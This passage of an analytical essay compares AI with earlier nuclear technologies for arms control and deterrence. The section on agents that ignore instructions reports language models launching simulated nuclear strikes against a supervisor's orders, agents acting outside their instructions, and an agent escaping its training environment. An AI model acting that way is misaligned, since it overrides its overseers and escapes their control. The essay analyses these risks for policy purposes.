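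Reagan was wrong about the technology and at best partly right about the response. Large arms reductions came later, but his refusal to confine the programme to the laboratory prevented a more sweeping agreement at the Reykjavik summit in 1986. Neither man's claim about the risk of war can be judged right or wrong.

Adding these two forecasts changes the overall scores only slightly, to 9 out of 12 for capability and 5 out of 10 for responses. But it removes the hopeful forecasters' lead on capability, which came from the choice of cases. They had scored 4.5 out of 5 and the fearful forecasters 3.5 out of 5, and now both groups score 4.5 out of 6. The fearful forecasters still did better on responses, with 3 out of 4 against 2 out of 6, though a dozen forecasts are too few for much confidence.

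### Forecasts that changed what happened

A warning can fail to come true because people act on it. In 1958 Wohlstetter argued that one outdated atomic bomb, dropped from an obsolete aircraft, might destroy a great many modern bombers and missiles on the ground. By the early 1960s the US Air Force kept about half of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. No surprise attack came, but that does not show he was wrong, because he was describing what could happen if the United States did nothing.

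A warning that led to action should be judged by whether the danger was real before anyone acted. The bombers of the mid-1950s were exposed, so the warning about them was accurate. The forecast of a window of vulnerability was wrong, because Soviet warheads missed by too much in flight tests in the late 1970s to pose the predicted threat. Believers could credit the American build-up with closing the window in time, but those tests took place years before the first MX missile entered service in 1986.

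Other forecasts are harder to judge. Some American projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s. Podvig's figures for 1985 imply about 6,400. The analysts may have exaggerated Soviet plans, but the count may also have been lower because both governments largely kept to the limits of the unratified SALT II treaty. Warnings about computers are hard to judge for a similar reason. NORAD changed its equipment and procedures after the false alarms of 1980, so critics of those systems may have helped to prevent the failures they predicted.

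A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. In June 1961 American air force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 1,450 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1966. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965, then grew quickly and reached 1,450 in 1971. By then the United States had built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because of earlier fears of a Soviet lead. Soviet leaders may have been catching up with a force that mistaken American forecasts had helped create, though they also had other reasons to build.

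If predictions that AI will expose mobile launchers lead Russia and China to use more decoys and keep more launchers on patrol, the launchers may stay hidden and the predictions will look mistaken. If the two countries build more missiles instead, the predictions will have helped to start an arms race even if the tracking never works. Analysts could make their forecasts easier to judge by stating now which countermeasures they assume and how many launchers they expect an attacker to be able to find by a given year.

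## Features of AI that none of the five technologies had

A historical analogy is useful only if the two cases share the mechanism that produced the effect, not just novelty, secrecy or power. Multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) made a first strike look more attractive because one missile could threaten several enemy missiles. An AI system that tracks mobile launchers is a very different technology, but it could create the same fear of losing a retaliatory force, so the lesson from MIRVs may still apply.

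*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) relies more on surface similarity. Fujimoto and Benz recount the nuclear arms race from the 1940s to the START treaty, then write that "one can insert AI in place of nuclear weapons" and see a similar history. But the superpowers deterred each other because each would have enough warheads left after any attack to retaliate, and copies of an AI model don't deter anyone in that way. Fujimoto and Benz accept that no analogy is perfect, and they chose this one partly because AI researchers already know the basic ideas of nuclear deterrence. That familiarity makes the comparison easy to explain, but it doesn't make it more likely to be right.

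### Software that nobody can count

A trained AI model is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can run as many copies as their chips allow, a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and its owner can improve it without changing anything a satellite could photograph. The United States could have checked a ban on MIRVs in 1969 because flight tests were visible, but algorithms can be tested indoors, out of view.

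Nuclear inspectors could also take physical measurements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Fujimoto and Benz point out that trained experts can check such a reading against an objective standard, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are learning which parts of a neural network represent which concepts, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

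Even a decisive advance in AI might go unnoticed. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters, and some senior American officials still refused to believe the result. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point that describes this episode, there will probably be no sign like that dust when a country first builds an AI that surpasses people in every field.

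The best reply is that software needs hardware, and few companies make the most advanced chips, while large data centres are hard to hide. But this helps only with the largest models. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would take 30,000 chips about 97 days. Training with 10²² operations, which should be ample for a program that recognises vehicles in photographs, would take 100 chips about three days. Even the most capable general models may fall below California's threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report.

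SALT and START are poor precedents for limits on AI because both depended on counting weapons. The scare over Soviet missile accuracy is a better precedent, because a government that cannot measure a rival's AI capability has to guess at it, as the United States had to guess at Soviet accuracy.

### Measuring ability instead of hardware

In late 2026 the leading AI companies discussed whether they could limit the ability of the models themselves. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal measurements and proposed perplexity as a common yardstick. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes a vast amount of text and learns to give a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the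 *i*-th token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better.

Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They supported using perplexity as the measure. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. SALT, by contrast, set numerical limits, relied on satellites to check them, and created a commission for disputes.

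Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

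Another drawback is that companies could easily cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every word containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. A company could cheat less obviously by training a model with a perplexity of 8 to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a billion. This would raise its perplexity to about 9.6 with hardly any loss of ability. Competent auditors might notice if they could read the training code and data.

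Companies may be reluctant to let auditors publish what they find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A military laboratory would have stronger reasons to keep such evidence secret.

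Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce behaviour that nobody intended. The comparison with MIRVs holds here because the mechanism is the same. SALT limited launchers because satellites could count them, and the competition moved to warheads, as Gerard Smith had warned. A limit on loss would restrict what is easiest to measure and leave companies free to switch to reinforcement learning.

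Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while a limit was in force, and could use them all at once if the limit lapsed. Similarly, the United States can put back the warheads it removed from its Minuteman III missiles. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity, because even a temporary slowdown would provide extra time and companies could improve the standard later.

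Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They define such work broadly because they think wrongly including an activity does less harm than wrongly leaving one out.

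None of these measures would show how a military uses AI. A model well within any perplexity limit could help find mobile launchers, and a program that only recognises images may have no perplexity. Limits on AI companies might delay new threats to nuclear forces, but a government worried about its launchers would learn more by counting the drones and fast missiles an attacker would need.

### Private companies in the lead

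A government is only one of many customers for the companies that build AI, and it may learn of an important advance from the company that made it. Kissinger and Allison considered this one of the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Companies also helped to build the earlier technologies. Lockheed made the Polaris missile, and IBM built the computers for the SAGE air defence network. But governments paid for that work and were almost the only customers.

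Private development also spreads the technology. Some companies publish models that anyone can download, and President Trump's administration has encouraged this. The Modern War Institute essay discusses South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons but has plans to use conventional missiles against North Korea's nuclear weapons. Better tracking software could make those plans more credible and North Korea more nervous. MIRVs and missile submarines did not create this problem because a non-nuclear state had no use for them.

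Governments still decide what enters their nuclear forces, and commercial rivalry has not made AI companies entirely secretive. OpenAI and Anthropic have published performance measurements that a state weapons laboratory would probably have classified. That private companies lead AI development mainly complicates arms control, because governments would need their cooperation to verify an agreement. It matters less for deterrence, because a Russian planner who fears American tracking software will fear it whether a company or the government wrote it.

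### One advance that threatens several forces

Accurate guidance threatened silos but did not help find submarines, which were tracked with a separate technology, microphones on the seabed. AI could help with several such tasks at once. Trinkunas and Lin describe a combination of AI-enabled surveillance, swarms of stealthy autonomous vehicles and very fast munitions that could put both mobile missiles and submarines at "some additional risk".

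The Scowcroft Commission calmed the fears of the early 1980s by pointing out that silos, bombers and submarines had different weaknesses. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of being able to destroy each of three such forces, and the chances are independent, its chance of being able to destroy all three is 1 in 1,000. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that a single advance exposes all three, and the total risk to each force is still 10 per cent, that chance rises to about 5 per cent, fifty times as high.

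Better software alone is unlikely to have that effect. Background noise in the ocean hides submarines, while mobile launchers are safe mainly because they can drive away before a warhead arrives. An algorithm does not remove both obstacles. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* assumes that AI will progress extremely fast but still argues that a state probably could not disarm a major rival by destroying its weapons. The attacker would have to destroy every kind of force at almost the same moment, and might have to spread many warheads over large areas of ocean to be sure of hitting the submarines. The 5 per cent in the example is probably much too high, but no government can measure the true figure.

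### Codebreaking and nuclear communications

AI has also begun to find weaknesses in encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found flaws in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect a newer set of American standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and did not publish their methods.

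The announcement does not imply that anyone can forge or block a nuclear launch order. The companies did not name an algorithm or mention nuclear systems. The flaws are probably in public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key over an open line, because that is what the newer standards replace. Nuclear commanders can send secret keys by courier instead. American launch crews have traditionally checked orders against codes on sealed cards received in advance, and a flaw in public-key mathematics would not reveal those codes.

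But the flaws could still expose information about nuclear forces. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications, urged operators of national security systems to adopt the newer standards faster. Under American law, those systems include military command and control. The agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages and that some equipment on sale today might be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). An enemy that decrypted years of stored messages about maintenance and exercises might learn where launchers or submarines usually go. The Soviet Union gained a similar advantage from John Walker, who gave it naval secrets, including the keys to encrypted messages.

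Foreign governments have less information to go on. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but said the same day, in a joint statement with two other agencies, that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Russian and Chinese planners also have to consider that American officials knew about the flaws before the public did, and may have used them. Any government can fix this weakness by changing its encryption, although replacing it throughout a nuclear force could take years.

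### Shared errors and agents that ignore instructions

American officers caught the false alarm of June 1980 partly because officers at different command posts saw different things. Copies of one AI model that receive the same data will usually make the same mistake, so asking a second copy adds little. Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which five language models acted as national leaders, and all of them escalated, sometimes suddenly. Xu and colleagues later ran simulations with 12 models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Companies have since replaced most of these models, but the results suggest that models from different companies can share dangerous tendencies.

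Shared faults are not entirely new. In 1966 American officials believed that about three quarters of one type of Polaris warhead were defective because of a problem with a safety device. Engineers could repair the warheads, and the Soviet Union could not have triggered the fault. An enemy can, however, search for an AI model's errors and trigger them, and officers prone to automation bias may not notice the errors.

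None of the earlier technologies could work around the people in charge of it. The faulty chip of 1980 sent false numbers, but it did not try to get past NORAD's safeguards. In August 2026 METR reported that AI agents in a test at OpenAI had acted outside their instructions. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. The Modern War Institute essay observes that nuclear safety has mostly meant controlling people through orders, locks and treaties, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

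These incidents involved AI companies, not armed forces, and nuclear states can keep such agents away from launch systems. Simple locks and isolated networks would stop most of what an agent could attempt. The systems that supply information to commanders are harder to isolate. The Pentagon's plan for joint command networks, which Fujimoto and Benz describe, relies on AI to interpret incoming data and links nuclear command and control to the same effort. To keep agents out of nuclear command, the Pentagon will have to decide which of those links to leave out.

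### Can nuclear forces adapt in time?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear war has been avoided partly because new weapons arrived slowly. If the United States had suddenly acquired a fully developed force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union depended on bombers, it might have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could adapt. Instead, each improvement was small and gradual enough for the other side to respond. Even MIRVs took the United States seven or eight years from first idea to deployment.

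AI is advancing much faster than the five earlier technologies did. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that charts Anthropic published in December 2026 included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public model. If AI took over much of military research, one country might gain years of progress before its rivals noticed.

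Nuclear forces, however, adopt new technology slowly, whatever the pace of research. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that sends orders to nuclear forces. Submarines take years to build, and even the new fuze for American submarine warheads took at least a decade. Missile defences are also slow to build. The Trump administration estimates that its planned Golden Dome shield will take three years, an estimate that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. Reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 space-based interceptors, according to the essay. A rival could add warheads while a shield was being built.

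Slow adoption does not protect both sides equally. An attacker might need only better software for satellites and drones already in service, while a defender may need new launchers or submarines. But the defender can quickly deploy decoys and change patrol routes, and the attacker would want to test its software for a long time before risking its own cities on it.

Speed is therefore most dangerous for states that cannot keep up. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that China will adapt because it has its own AI industry, and says small nuclear powers are the most exposed. It also predicts that Russia's other sources of power will decline because it cannot compete in AI, leaving it to rely on nuclear weapons. That seems too confident, since Russia's large and varied arsenal would be hard to destroy even with much better tracking. But if Russian leaders lost confidence in their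 mobile launchers and submarines, they could turn to launch on warning, which needs no advanced AI and leaves them only minutes to recognise a false alarm.
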